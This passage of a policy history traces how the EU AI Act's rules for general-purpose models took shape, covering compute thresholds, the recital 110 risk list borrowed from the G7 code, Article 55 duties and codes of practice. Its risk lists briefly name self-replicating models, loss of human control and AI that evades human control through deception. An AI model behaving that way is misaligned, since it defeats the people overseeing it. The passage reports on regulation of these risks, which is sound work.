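The two thresholds also had slightly different purposes. The order targeted models that might help people make weapons or launch cyberattacks, and in 2023 its drafters could reasonably expect the worst of these dangers to come from models larger than GPT-4. The EU wanted to identify the most advanced models already available. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that it is unclear whether "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", the July paper's standard, are the same as the EU's high-impact capabilities. If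 they are not, there was no reason for the thresholds to match.

### Did the order provide political cover?

The order could still have helped supporters of a compute threshold, even though they had the idea first. After 30 October, they could answer the objection that the method was untested or peculiar to Europe by pointing out that the US government had adopted it. Google's complaint that the tiers were out of step with international approaches also became harder to sustain, at least on compute. Before the talks broke down, Pouget had suggested using the order as a reference in this way.

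This is plausible for the method but less so for the final number. A negotiator worried that Europe would look stricter than the United States had reason to keep 10^26. The EU instead set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and attached heavier duties to it. The lower figure also brought European developers closer to the upper tier. In March 2024, Clark guessed that Mistral's latest large model had cost more than $10 million to train and so had probably crossed the EU threshold, while very few companies had spent the roughly $100 million needed to reach the American one.

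The presidency's draft of 28 November is therefore the best evidence that the American order gave hesitant governments political cover, since it offered them the same threshold as the order. But the negotiators abandoned that threshold within eight days, and the three governments that had opposed tiers accepted the lower figure of 10^25, so matching the American threshold was not what persuaded them.

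### What happened to 10^26

The threshold of 10^26 operations remained in US policy after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Shortly before leaving office that month, the Biden administration had also used it in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the framework used the threshold to identify "controlled models" that faced a number of requirements. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025.

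The 10^26 threshold lasted longer in state law than in federal policy. California's SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, became law in September 2025 and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. New York's RAISE Act, which became law that December, uses the same threshold.

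The federal government has moved away from compute thresholds. Trump's order of June 2026 relies on classified tests of cyber capabilities, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for defining which models the order covers. These tests resemble the performance testing that Google recommended to the EU in 2023. They may identify dangerous models more accurately than a count of operations does. But outsiders cannot check the results, while they can apply a compute threshold if they have a reasonable estimate of a model's size and training data.

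### A lower threshold for general-purpose models

The AI Act has no compute threshold for the lower tier, which covers all general-purpose models. The recitals, the explanatory passages that precede a law's articles, give only a rough indication of which models are general enough to qualify. The December compromise proposed that a model could qualify if it had at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision.

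The Commission had to turn this into something companies could use before the duties began to apply in August 2025. Its working paper from earlier that year proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final versions. The Commission raised the threshold to 10^23 in its final guidelines of 18 July 2025. The model must also be able to generate text or speech, or to make images or video from text, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025). The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example easily meets the compute test, so it would have the basic duties but not the heavier ones.

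The final figure is supposed to correspond to a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. But such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 operations under the rule of thumb. With 2 trillion tokens, it would use only 1.2 × 10^22, close to the figure in the working paper. The increase therefore kept many small models below the threshold, including some with more than a billion parameters.

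The EU's 10^23 threshold is the same as the order's threshold for biological models, but the match seems to be a coincidence. The order used the figure to single out a narrow class of models that might be especially dangerous, while the EU uses it as a minimum for ordinary general-purpose models.

The guidelines do not bind the courts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company near the threshold has good reason to follow them even if it disagrees.

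### Is 10^25 out of date?

Clark predicted in March 2024 that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had expected, because 10^25 operations was already affordable. By April 2026 this was happening. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

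The version of Article 51 dated 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25. That version includes the amendments made by the Digital Omnibus on AI, so legislators had revised the Act without changing the number. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Companies had faced no penalties before then, so exceeding the threshold now has greater consequences. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

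Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models were trained with more than 10^25 operations, because developers often keep their training compute secret. To find likely candidates, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, starts with companies known to have enough hardware for large training runs. It then searches public benchmarks for other models that score at least as well as the weakest models known to have passed the threshold, such as the original GPT-4. A high score doesn't prove that a model passed the threshold, since an efficient model could match GPT-4 with much less compute.

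Despite this uncertainty, the number of models above the threshold is clearly set to grow. The Future Society counted two in December 2023, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Even the lower figure is more than fifty times the count available to the negotiators. The range is wide because the forecast depends on how fast companies expand their training runs and how many companies can afford them.

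The strongest argument for raising the threshold is that the Act's own standard for the upper tier rises as the best models improve. That tier is for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but the threshold stays at 10^25 operations until the Commission changes it. A new model that only equals GPT-4 is no longer among the most advanced, yet the law presumes that it is if its training exceeded the threshold. Its provider can contest the presumption, but the negotiators designed that procedure for exceptions. If dozens of providers used it every year, the AI Office would spend its time on models that worry few people.

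Better algorithms are a reason not to raise the threshold. A developer in 2026 can get more out of 10^25 operations than OpenAI could when it trained GPT-4, so a model at the threshold may be more dangerous than the ones the Commission had in mind in 2023. If GPT-4's capabilities justified extra duties then, they could still justify them now, even though better models exist, and a lower threshold might be necessary to cover every model that has them.

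Which argument is better depends on what the upper tier is for. The Commission's later guidance leans towards the first, saying that the models with systemic risk may change over time as the state of the art advances and society adapts to more capable models. On this view, the regulator should concentrate on new models because people adapt to older ones. That is reasonable for risks such as disinformation, where companies and the public can build up defences, but less convincing for biological weapons, because an older model's advice doesn't become safer with time.

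Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed that regulators and expert groups assess the thresholds continuously and review them at regular intervals, to avoid a political fight over each new figure. They also called for clearer rules on when a company can be reasonably certain that it will cross a threshold, which matters because the duty to notify can begin before training ends.

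A tenfold increase would raise the EU threshold to 10^26, the number in the presidency's draft of 28 November 2023 and now in Californian and New York law. Companies would then have the same threshold on both sides of the Atlantic. The EU would also adopt the American figure after all, although the US federal government has moved away from it.

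## Which risks and duties the AI Act took from the international texts

EU drafters copied the American definition of a floating-point operation and took a longer passage from abroad for recital 110 of the AI Act, which explains what systemic risks are. Recitals help courts and companies interpret a law but do not create duties. Article 55 sets out the duties for the most capable models. Foreign influence is harder to demonstrate there because the EU had its own sources for most of these duties.

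### Where the list of risks came from

The first part of the AI Act's *Recital 110* covers harms already familiar in EU law, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, threats to public health and democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess several similar risks. The second part of the recital lists risks that "international approaches have so far identified", but does not name those approaches.

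| Risk in the second part of recital 110 | White House list, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse and loss of control | Not a separate item | Not a separate item |
| Chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | No | Added by the G7 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Control of physical systems | Yes | Yes |
| Interference with critical infrastructure | No | Added by the G7 |
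| Models that copy themselves | Yes | Yes |
| Models that train other models | No | Added by the G7 |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Yes |
| Disinformation and harm to privacy | No | Added by the G7 |
| A chain reaction affecting a city or community | No | Added by the G7 |

The EU added no risk of its own to this part of the recital. Ten of the eleven items are in the G7 code, in the same order, and five of those were already on the White House list. The other item, on misuse and loss of control, comes from the Bletchley summit. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) contains the same phrase, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI that does not do what people want.

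The eight companies that joined the White House scheme in September 2023 accepted the same list of five risks. However, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) asked them to test for each risk only where it was relevant to the model's capabilities and use. The document also compared each company's new models with that company's own best model, instead of the best in the industry.

The subjects on the list are weak evidence of copying. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that OpenAI's March 2023 safety report on GPT-4 already covered weapons, cybersecurity, disinformation, privacy and bias. Anyone compiling a list of AI risks that year would probably have included most of them.

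The wording is much stronger evidence, partly because recital 110 copies a mistake from the G7 code. The White House list refers to the "development, design, acquisition, or use" of weapons. The G7 code omits the comma after "design", and the recital has the same phrase, "design acquisition". The recital also repeats the G7's awkward "an entire domain activity" in the item on chain reactions. The White House list therefore reached EU law through the G7 code. The US order of 30 October is an unlikely source for this passage because it describes the weapons and cyber risks in different words, and its third example, AI that evades human control through deception, is not in the recital.

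The EU drafters shortened the passages they borrowed. They dropped the G7's reference to non-state actors who might seek weapons, and its caveat, copied from the White House, that cyber capabilities can be useful for defence. Defensive use still matters in American policy. Under the White House order of June 2026, developers and the government can choose trusted partners to receive advanced models early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

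### When the list entered the draft

The draft rules on general-purpose models that the Spanish presidency of the Council of the European Union sent to ambassadors on 28 November 2023 did not include the list. They had only a short definition of systemic risk, which covered serious harm to "products, capital and services" and to society as a whole. It mentioned national security, public policy and public health, but not weapons, cyberattacks or self-replication.

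Eight days later, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December contained the list almost exactly as it appears in the final Act. That document revised the second version of a Commission proposal, so the Commission may have added the list a few days earlier. The Commission is the most likely author because it had taken part in the G7 talks and its president had spoken at Bletchley.

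The drafters were in a hurry, and the December text contains the garbled phrase "international approaches such have so far identified". It also lacks a comma, and a word is missing from the item on cyber capabilities. Negotiators reworked the recitals in January 2024 to match the agreed articles, according to a later note from the Council of the European Union. The final version corrects the garbled phrase and replaces "devote attention", the G7's phrase, with "pay attention", but it still lacks the comma and the missing word.

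By the time the list appeared, the presidency had been using the term "systemic risks" for seven weeks and had proposed extra duties for the models that posed them. The EU therefore took examples of these risks from the G7 and Bletchley texts, rather than the category itself, when the negotiators needed to explain what the category covered.

Using these examples also had a political advantage. France, Germany and Italy, the most reluctant governments, had already approved both the G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration, so drafters could avoid a new argument in the last week of negotiations by reusing the risks listed there. There is no direct evidence that anyone reasoned this way, but it would explain why the drafters kept so close to the original wording.

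The definition of the most capable models may also draw on the Bletchley Declaration, which describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The Spanish presidency's draft of 28 November defines high-impact capabilities in nearly the same way, and that definition is still in the Act. But this is weaker evidence of borrowing than the copied comma, because "match or exceed" is a common expression. Wording similar to the declaration's was also circulating before the summit. The Bletchley governments wrote that AI capabilities were "not fully understood", and the presidency had used almost the same words two weeks earlier.

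The American definition of a floating-point operation entered the AI Act's text before the list of risks did. The draft of 28 November already included it, next to the American threshold of 10^26 operations. The Council's January note confirms that 10^26 was in the Council's negotiating mandate, and that the final figure of 10^25 was higher than Parliament had initially wanted.

### Why the list fits the Act imperfectly

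The G7 could list very different dangers together because it did not define systemic risk, but the EU had to fit them to a legal definition. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

Some of the borrowed risks do not easily meet this condition. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that researchers had found most of the risks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in smaller, earlier models too. A provider could argue that bias, for example, is not a systemic risk in the legal sense. Recital 110 names bias, but a recital cannot override an article. The same argument would fail for a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon if weaker models could not give that help.

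Legislators made another part of the definition easier to meet. In the text of 6 December, a risk counted as systemic only if it had a significant effect on the EU market due to the model's reach and also involved foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. In the final Act, the effect on the market can come from either the model's reach or the harm, which makes it easier to cover a dangerous model with few users.

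### Article 55 beside the foreign texts

Article 55 of the EU AI Act imposes four main duties on providers of models with systemic risk, each with at least a partial counterpart abroad. The US order, as published in the Federal Register, contains only reporting duties, so it often requires reports on practices that the EU makes mandatory.

| Duty in Article 55 | White House commitments | G7 code | Executive Order 14110 |
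|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing | Internal and external red-teaming | Internal and independent external testing | Report red-team results |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Testing, but no explicit promise to fix what it finds | Mitigate the risks that testing identifies | Describe any safety measures taken |
| Report serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Share information on dangers, but no incident reports | Document incidents and share information about them | None |
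| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | Protect unreleased model weights | Protect weights, algorithms, servers and datasets | Report how training and weights are protected |

The G7 code is the closest match, since it covers all four subjects. The main difference is that the EU made its duties legally binding, writing that providers "shall" act where the G7 had written that organisations "should", and backed them with fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, higher than the 2 percent or €10 million that Parliament had proposed in June 2023.

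The drafting history of each duty suggests that it came at least partly from sources in Brussels, so its match with the G7 text does not prove that the EU took it from there.

The G7 code and the US order may have helped bring the duty to carry out adversarial testing back into the AI Act, but they did not introduce it. The Spanish presidency had proposed external red-teaming for very capable models on 17 October, before either text came out. Its draft of 28 November required every provider to evaluate its models, but providers only had to describe adversarial testing in their technical documentation "where applicable". By 6 December, negotiators had limited the duty to evaluate to models with systemic risk and made adversarial testing compulsory for those models.

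Parliament's text of June 2023 already required providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Between 28 November and 6 December, negotiators extended the AI Act's mitigation duty from risks in a model's release and use to risks in its development as well. This matters if a model causes harm inside the company before release. The G7 code also covers development, but the negotiators changed only one word, which is too little to show where the idea came from.

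The draft of 28 November contained the duty to report incidents in almost its final form. The G7 code covered incidents, and von der Leyen had called for incident reporting at Bletchley. But the AI Act already had a provision on serious incidents involving high-risk systems, so drafters could have extended that idea to models. The White House commitments and the US order are unlikely sources, because neither includes a duty to report incidents.

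The presidency's draft of 28 November also included a cybersecurity duty. Like the G7's version, it is broader than the White House commitment on unreleased model weights. The EU may not have taken it from the G7, though, since any law on valuable software would probably cover security. The wording of Article 55 is too short to show where the duty came from.

### Wording that arrived after the deal

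The recitals that explain these duties show the borrowing more clearly. The European Commission's *Recital 115* suggests protecting models by securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". It then lists operational security measures, cybersecurity policies, technical solutions and access controls, "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". The G7 code lists the same four things to protect and the same kinds of measures, and uses the same closing phrase.

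The European Commission's Recital 114 resembles the code more loosely. It lists "accountability and governance processes" as an example of risk-management policies, as the G7 did. It also calls for appropriate measures throughout a model's life and cooperation with "relevant actors". These phrases are common in policy documents, and the recital also mentions post-market monitoring, a standard part of EU product law.

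The compromise text of 6 December contains neither recital, so the drafters probably added the G7's security language after the political agreement, most likely during the technical work of January 2024. That language can't have persuaded anyone to accept the deal, but it shows that the drafters were still borrowing wording from the G7 code.

This wording could also have reached the Act through a proposed compromise that Stanford CRFM published on 1 December 2023. The proposal included cybersecurity and risk-management duties in nearly the same words as the G7 code. The researchers named the code and the US order as direct inspirations, and credited the order in particular for internal red-teaming. They were also advising EU legislators, so drafters could have read the proposal. But the closing phrase about circumstances and risks is in the G7 code and recital 115, and not in Stanford's version,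 so somebody probably worked from the code itself for at least that passage.

### What the Act left out

The biggest omission is public reporting on new models' capabilities, limits and testing, which the White House commitments and the G7 code both included. The AI Act requires providers to document much of this information, but they have to share it only with the AI Office, on request, and with companies that build on their models.

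The Act is also weaker on independent testing than the White House commitments and the G7 code, because Article 55 does not specify who should do the testing. Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", and only "as appropriate", so a provider could reasonably argue that its own staff may do all the testing. Google had asked the EU in October 2023 not to impose a universal mandate for external red-teaming, and the final text is consistent with that request.

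Several smaller promises have no equivalent in Article 55. It does not require rewards for outsiders who find flaws, a programme to detect insider threats, or the exchange of safety information between companies. It also leaves out the commitments to prioritise safety research and to build AI for problems such as climate change. A regulator would struggle to decide whether a company had done enough of either, which made them unsuitable as legal duties.

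The draft of 28 November required providers of all general-purpose models to make AI-generated sound, images, video and text detectable by machines. By 6 December, negotiators had moved this labelling duty to a separate article on transparency.

The text of 6 December would have required providers of models with systemic risk to track and report energy consumption. A week earlier, the presidency had asked member states whether they could accept energy measurements in the codes of practice. The duty had no close foreign equivalent, and Parliament had wanted energy rules for foundation models since June, so the demand was European. Negotiators weakened it late in the process by dropping the duty from Article 55 and keeping energy use as an item in the technical documentation.

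### Checking Stanford's comparison

Bommasani, Hau and colleagues sorted the Act's rules for general-purpose models into 25 requirements in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, published the day the Act entered into force in August 2024. Most were duties to disclose information to governments or to companies building on the models. They found only one duty to inform the public, which was to publish a summary of training data. Most of the requirements to take action, such as reducing risks, applied only to models with systemic risk.

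Stanford researchers compared the Act with Parliament's June 2023 position and their own December proposal. The three largely agreed on what companies should disclose but not on who should receive it. Parliament and the researchers had favoured disclosure to the public. Parliament, the White House and the G7 had all supported some form of public reporting, which suggests that it was dropped during the EU's internal negotiations.

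Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the Act lacks adverse reporting, "in contrast to the G7 Code of Conduct". Taken literally, this is wrong, because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. They themselves list incident reporting among the Act's duties.

The same article later limits this claim to reports from "parties beyond model developers", such as users. The narrower claim is correct, because Article 55 has no channel for such reports. A hospital that discovers a dangerous fault in a model cannot use Article 55 to make the provider accept its report or pass it on to a public authority.

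The G7 code goes only somewhat further than Article 55 in inviting reports from outsiders. It only encouraged companies to accept such reports, and the G7 did not create the central government platform for them that Stanford had recommended. Article 55 does more to make providers themselves report.

The critics also objected that the AI Act gives independent researchers no right of access to models, a criticism that doesn't depend on the G7 code. They contrasted the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, another EU law, which does provide for researcher access. Negotiators therefore had an EU precedent and chose not to follow it.

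### Duties with no foreign counterpart

The clearest European additions are two duties for providers of nearly all general-purpose models, including those below the systemic-risk tier. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. The White House commitments and the reporting items in the US order contain neither duty. The G7 encouraged companies to respect copyright, but did not ask for a specific policy or a public summary.

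The copyright policy builds on a 2019 EU directive that lets companies copy protected works to analyse text and data. Rights holders can opt out, except where the copying is for scientific research, so a model provider must have a way to identify and respect these opt-outs. This duty was already in the presidency's draft of 28 November and changed little afterwards.

The training-data summary came from Parliament, which had wanted it to cover only copyrighted material, but the final duty covers training content in general. According to a note in the text of 6 December, the summary should be "comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". For example, a provider could list its main databases and describe its other sources in ordinary language, using a template from the AI Office. Rights holders would learn roughly where a provider got its data, but not necessarily whether it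 had used a particular book or photograph.

Providers must also give technical information to companies that build on their models. This duty partly overlaps with the G7 code, since the G7 wanted its public transparency reports to be clear enough for such companies to use. The debate within Europe also had some influence on the duty. France, Germany and Italy had wanted to make model cards compulsory, and according to a footnote in both drafts, the drafters planned to mention them as a possible format for technical documentation.

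Negotiators kept the requirements for a copyright policy and a training-data summary even for open-source models, which are exempt from many of the other duties unless they pose systemic risks. They also addressed the fear that Europe would put its own developers at a disadvantage. According to the text of 6 December, a provider that offers a model in the EU should respect EU copyright rules wherever it trained the model. The stated aim was to stop any provider from gaining an advantage in the EU market through lower copyright standards. The EU therefore applied its own copyright rules to foreign developers without waiting for other governments to adopt similar ones.

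## How codes of conduct became the AI Act's codes of practice

France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of legal duties for foundation models. The AI Act contains both the duties and codes of practice that help companies meet them. Negotiators worked out this combination in less than three weeks, between 19 November and the first session of the final trilogue.

### From the Commission's text to the 27 November meeting

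The Commission circulated its compromise on Sunday 19 November, a day after the three governments' non-paper. It kept the two tiers and introduced codes of practice for models with systemic risks. Providers of these models would also have duties on transparency and risk mitigation, according to *EU AI Legislation* (2023), a short summary of the proposal. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) said the text weakened the rules overall but became the basis for further talks.

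The Commission had taken up codes, the instrument the three governments favoured, without accepting their reason for favouring it. Codes had been part of the negotiation before the non-paper. On 17 October the Spanish presidency had proposed a voluntary code on systemic risk alongside legal duties, and Google had suggested a code instead of most such duties. But the non-paper made it very difficult to reach a deal without a prominent role for codes.

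The Council's telecommunications working party planned to discuss foundation models on 21 November. Members of Parliament would meet separately that day, then have dinner with the presidency and the Commission, according to BHRRC's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct*. Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November* reported that the governments would try again on 23 November to reach a common position.

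At a meeting on 27 November, the presidency told Parliament that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. Parliament would accept a code only in addition to binding duties. According to Agence Europe, Parliament wanted all providers to give technical information to the companies using their models. For models with systemic risks, it also wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation, testing and environmental impact. The future AI Office would be able to examine a provider's documentation and evaluate the model. Parliament offered some flexibility on scope, suggesting an exclusion for models used in fundamental research and criteria that the EU could update as technology changed.

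### What the presidency offered on 28 November

The presidency changed course a day later and asked the member states' ambassadors for a revised mandate that included duties for model providers (Council of the European Union, document 16097/23). The presidency called these duties "only very limited obligations", perhaps to reassure reluctant governments, but they would be part of the law. Its refusal on 27 November may simply have reflected the mandate it had at the time.

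The draft let the Commission approve codes of practice. A provider that followed an approved code would have a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities would assume it met the duties the code covered unless there was evidence that it did not.

A provider that did not join the code would have to show the Commission by other means that it complied. It could use "relevant self- or co-regulatory instruments", which the draft did not name. The G7 code was arguably one of them, so if negotiators had kept this clause, a company might have cited its adherence to that code as evidence that it complied with EU law.

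Providers of the most capable models could choose whether to follow a code, but they would have to help the Commission arrange for one. The clause requiring this help also required them to take international approaches into account.

The presidency also planned to enforce the rules gently at first. Officials could hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before requesting information or ordering changes, and could make any commitments the company offered legally binding. The draft left the maximum fine blank and suggested imposing no fines until a year after the detailed rules came out. When setting a fine, the Commission would have to consider the company's commitments under a code.

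The ambassadors were due to discuss the proposal on 1 December. France, Germany and Italy still did not support the presidency's approach, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

### How the codes lost ground by 6 December

*Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, the text under negotiation when the final trilogue opened, gave codes a weaker legal effect. Providers could rely on a code to demonstrate compliance only until the EU published a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Only the standard would bring the presumption of conformity, which would require authorities to start from the assumption that a company complied. Following a code would give a company evidence in its favour, but not that presumption.

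The reference to other self-regulatory instruments was gone, and providers outside the code now had to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission's approval. In the final Act, the Commission assesses these means rather than approving them, which sounds less like a requirement to get permission.

Negotiators had also removed providers' duty to help draw up codes. They moved the phrase about international approaches to a new instruction for the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the codes. Providers therefore no longer had to consider the G7 code, even when helping to write the European one.

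Under the text of 6 December, the Commission could also write its own rules through an implementing act if no code was finished in time or the AI Office found the code inadequate. Companies therefore could not avoid detailed requirements by refusing to cooperate.

Some changes favoured the more reluctant governments. Under the November draft, a model with at least 10,000 business users in the EU would have been presumed to have a significant market impact, one of the grounds for putting it in the upper tier. By 6 December, the number of users was only one of several criteria for the AI Office to weigh. Mistral, which had released its first model openly, also stood to benefit from the exemption for open-source models.

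### What each side won

The final trilogue began at 3 p.m. on 6 December, and negotiators settled the rules for models during the 22-hour first session. They finished the rest of the law shortly before midnight on 8 December. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach to foundation models "seems to have prevailed". The codes that France, Germany and Italy wanted would still exist, but their role would be to help companies comply with the law.

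| | Non-paper, 18 November | Presidency's draft, 28 November | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for models | A compulsory model card | Basic duties for all models and further ones for those with systemic risks | Basic duties for nearly all models and further ones for those with systemic risks |
| Role of codes | The main source of rules | A way to comply, with a presumption of conformity | A way to comply until a harmonised standard exists, without that presumption |
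| Providers outside a code | No equivalent duties beyond the model card | Must show compliance by other means, including self-regulation | Must show other adequate means of compliance |
| Fines | None at first, and later only for repeated breaches of transparency rules | Amount left open, with a possible one-year delay | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, starting a year after the duties |

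Parliament won on the main question, and the law itself imposes duties on model providers. Even a company that refuses to sign a code must assess its model's systemic risks if the model is in the upper tier. Parliament also secured fines and a central authority to impose them.

The three governments won companies more time and flexibility. They had asked for an initial period without sanctions, and the Act gave providers a year between the start of their duties and the first possible fines. However, the power to fine then took effect automatically, without the impact assessment or repeated breaches that the non-paper had required. Member states also gained some influence over the codes through the AI Board, where their representatives help the AI Office monitor and assess them.

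Parliament made concessions elsewhere in the law. Agence Europe reported that the Council seemed to have the advantage in the second session, which covered banned uses of AI and national security. For example, governments kept the option of using live facial recognition in public for some serious crimes. They may have accepted the rules for models more readily because they expected gains like these, but negotiators settled those rules first, and no document links the two concessions.

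Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, welcomed the deal in language close to that of the three governments. Breton (2023) called the Act "a launchpad for EU startups and researchers" in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*. But Euractiv reported that France, Germany and Italy received the deal coldly, and that governments informally tried to influence the text during the technical work that followed. The ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the resulting text on 2 February 2024.

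### How a company shows that it complies

The Act states model providers' duties in general terms. For example, a provider of a model with systemic risk must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", but the Act does not specify how many people may have access to the model or how often the provider must test its defences. A code of practice fills in such details.

Providers have the same legal duty whether or not they sign a code, but signing usually makes it easier to show that they meet it. A provider that signs can point to the measures it has taken under the code, and the AI Office can check whether it keeps its promises. A provider that does not sign must explain its own security measures and why they are adequate.

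Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the codes "taking into account international approaches" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 56*). It may invite providers and national authorities to help draw them up, with support from civil society, academics and others. The codes should explain how to keep technical documentation up to date, how detailed the summary of training data must be, and how to identify, assess and manage systemic risks. Lower-tier providers can limit themselves to the parts on documentation, copyright and training data.

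The Commission can also give a code "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act does not specify how this affects companies that have not signed the code. On a strict reading, they would have to follow it too, because it would become the only accepted way to comply. That would turn a voluntary code into something close to legislation, so the Commission has good reason to use the power sparingly.

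*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* questioned the plan to replace codes with standards, because companies and civil society groups would put much work into a code that might soon be superseded. Standards bodies work by consensus, which takes time, and a uniform standard might suit tests of a model's capabilities better than measures to reduce risks that depend on context. Codes also have weaknesses, because they rely on companies to report on themselves and agree on common methods. The first code has had no competing standard, and the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models when the code came out.

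### Was the G7 code the model?

EU drafters could not have taken the mechanism for codes of practice from the G7 code, because in 2023 that code had no signatories, reporting or legal effect. They had closer models in two EU laws.

The AI Act's procedure for drawing up codes comes largely from Article 45 of the Digital Services Act. Under both laws, officials are to "encourage and facilitate" codes at EU level. The codes should have clear objectives and key performance indicators, and participants should report regularly on what they have done. Both laws also require the indicators to reflect "differences in size and capacity between different participants". The overlap is too long and specific to be accidental, and this wording was already in the presidency's draft of 28 November.

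A code has a legal effect similar to that of a code under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2016, which lets a company use its adherence to an approved code as an element in demonstrating compliance. The text of 6 December also borrowed the idea of general validity from the GDPR, but mistakenly kept the GDPR's article number. It required the Commission to follow the procedure "set out in Article 93(2)", although the draft AI Act ended at Article 85. Article 93(2) of the GDPR sets out that procedure, and the GDPR's own clause on general validity ends with the same reference. The final AI Act corrects the number to Article 98(2).

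The name "code of practice" may come from the EU's 2018 code on disinformation, since both the G7 and the three governments wrote of codes of conduct, but Google had also used the term in October, which weakens the inference. The disinformation code probably contributed more through the experience it gave EU officials. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that the Commission had spent a decade promoting codes on subjects such as hate speech, child safety and disinformation, often where governments were reluctant to agree on common rules. By 2023 it was turning many of them into codes under the Digital Services Act, backed by legal duties. Tudorache's complaint that voluntary compliance had failed against disinformation was also an argument for combining codes with legal duties.

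The G7 code had a clearer influence on what the codes of practice would cover. The recital that explains systemic risk includes the G7 code's list of risks, and Article 56 requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when organising a code. But the article names no international text, and the office could have met the requirement by studying the G7 code and then choosing different measures.

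*The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and describes the AI Act itself as "inspired by" the G7 code. That fits the list of risks, but it is misleading for the law as a whole, which the Commission proposed two and a half years before the G7 code existed, and for the codes of practice, whose procedure came from EU law.

### The code of July 2025

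The process began in the summer of 2024, when the AI Office invited participants and received 427 responses to a consultation. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting. The Commission chose independent experts to lead the drafting (EPRS, 2025). The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and consulted companies, civil society and governments between drafts. This was far from the self-regulation that the three governments had proposed, because companies commented on a text that the experts were writing.

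According to CSIS, the first draft of the EU code several times recalled the principle of taking international approaches into account. By then the AI Office could draw on more than the G7 code. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (interface, 2025) places the EU code in a line of international work that includes the G7 process, the new AI safety institutes and the voluntary commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised there to define the level of severe risk they would consider intolerable.

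Drafting the code reopened a 2023 dispute over which systemic risks providers had to address. In March 2025, AI Act negotiators from both sides of the December 2023 talks, including Benifei and a representative of the former Spanish presidency, wrote jointly to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They argued that the draft confused the Act's criteria for putting a model in the upper tier, which concern its capabilities, with the risks its provider must then assess. They wanted the code to protect health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, and asked Virkkunen to reject it if it did not (Benifei (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*).

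The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May. Companies then had just over three weeks to study it before their duties began on 2 August. According to LexBlog, the transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

The safety chapter requires all signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The G7 code covers the first two and the Bletchley Declaration covers loss of control, so these international texts influenced the code of practice through the AI Act's recital on systemic risk. Signatories must also look for other risks, such as those to fundamental rights.

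The chapter requires companies to describe what level of systemic risk they would accept and to estimate when a future model might exceed the highest risk tier they have reached so far (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). These requirements are closer to the Seoul commitments than to the G7 code, which has no tiers or thresholds.

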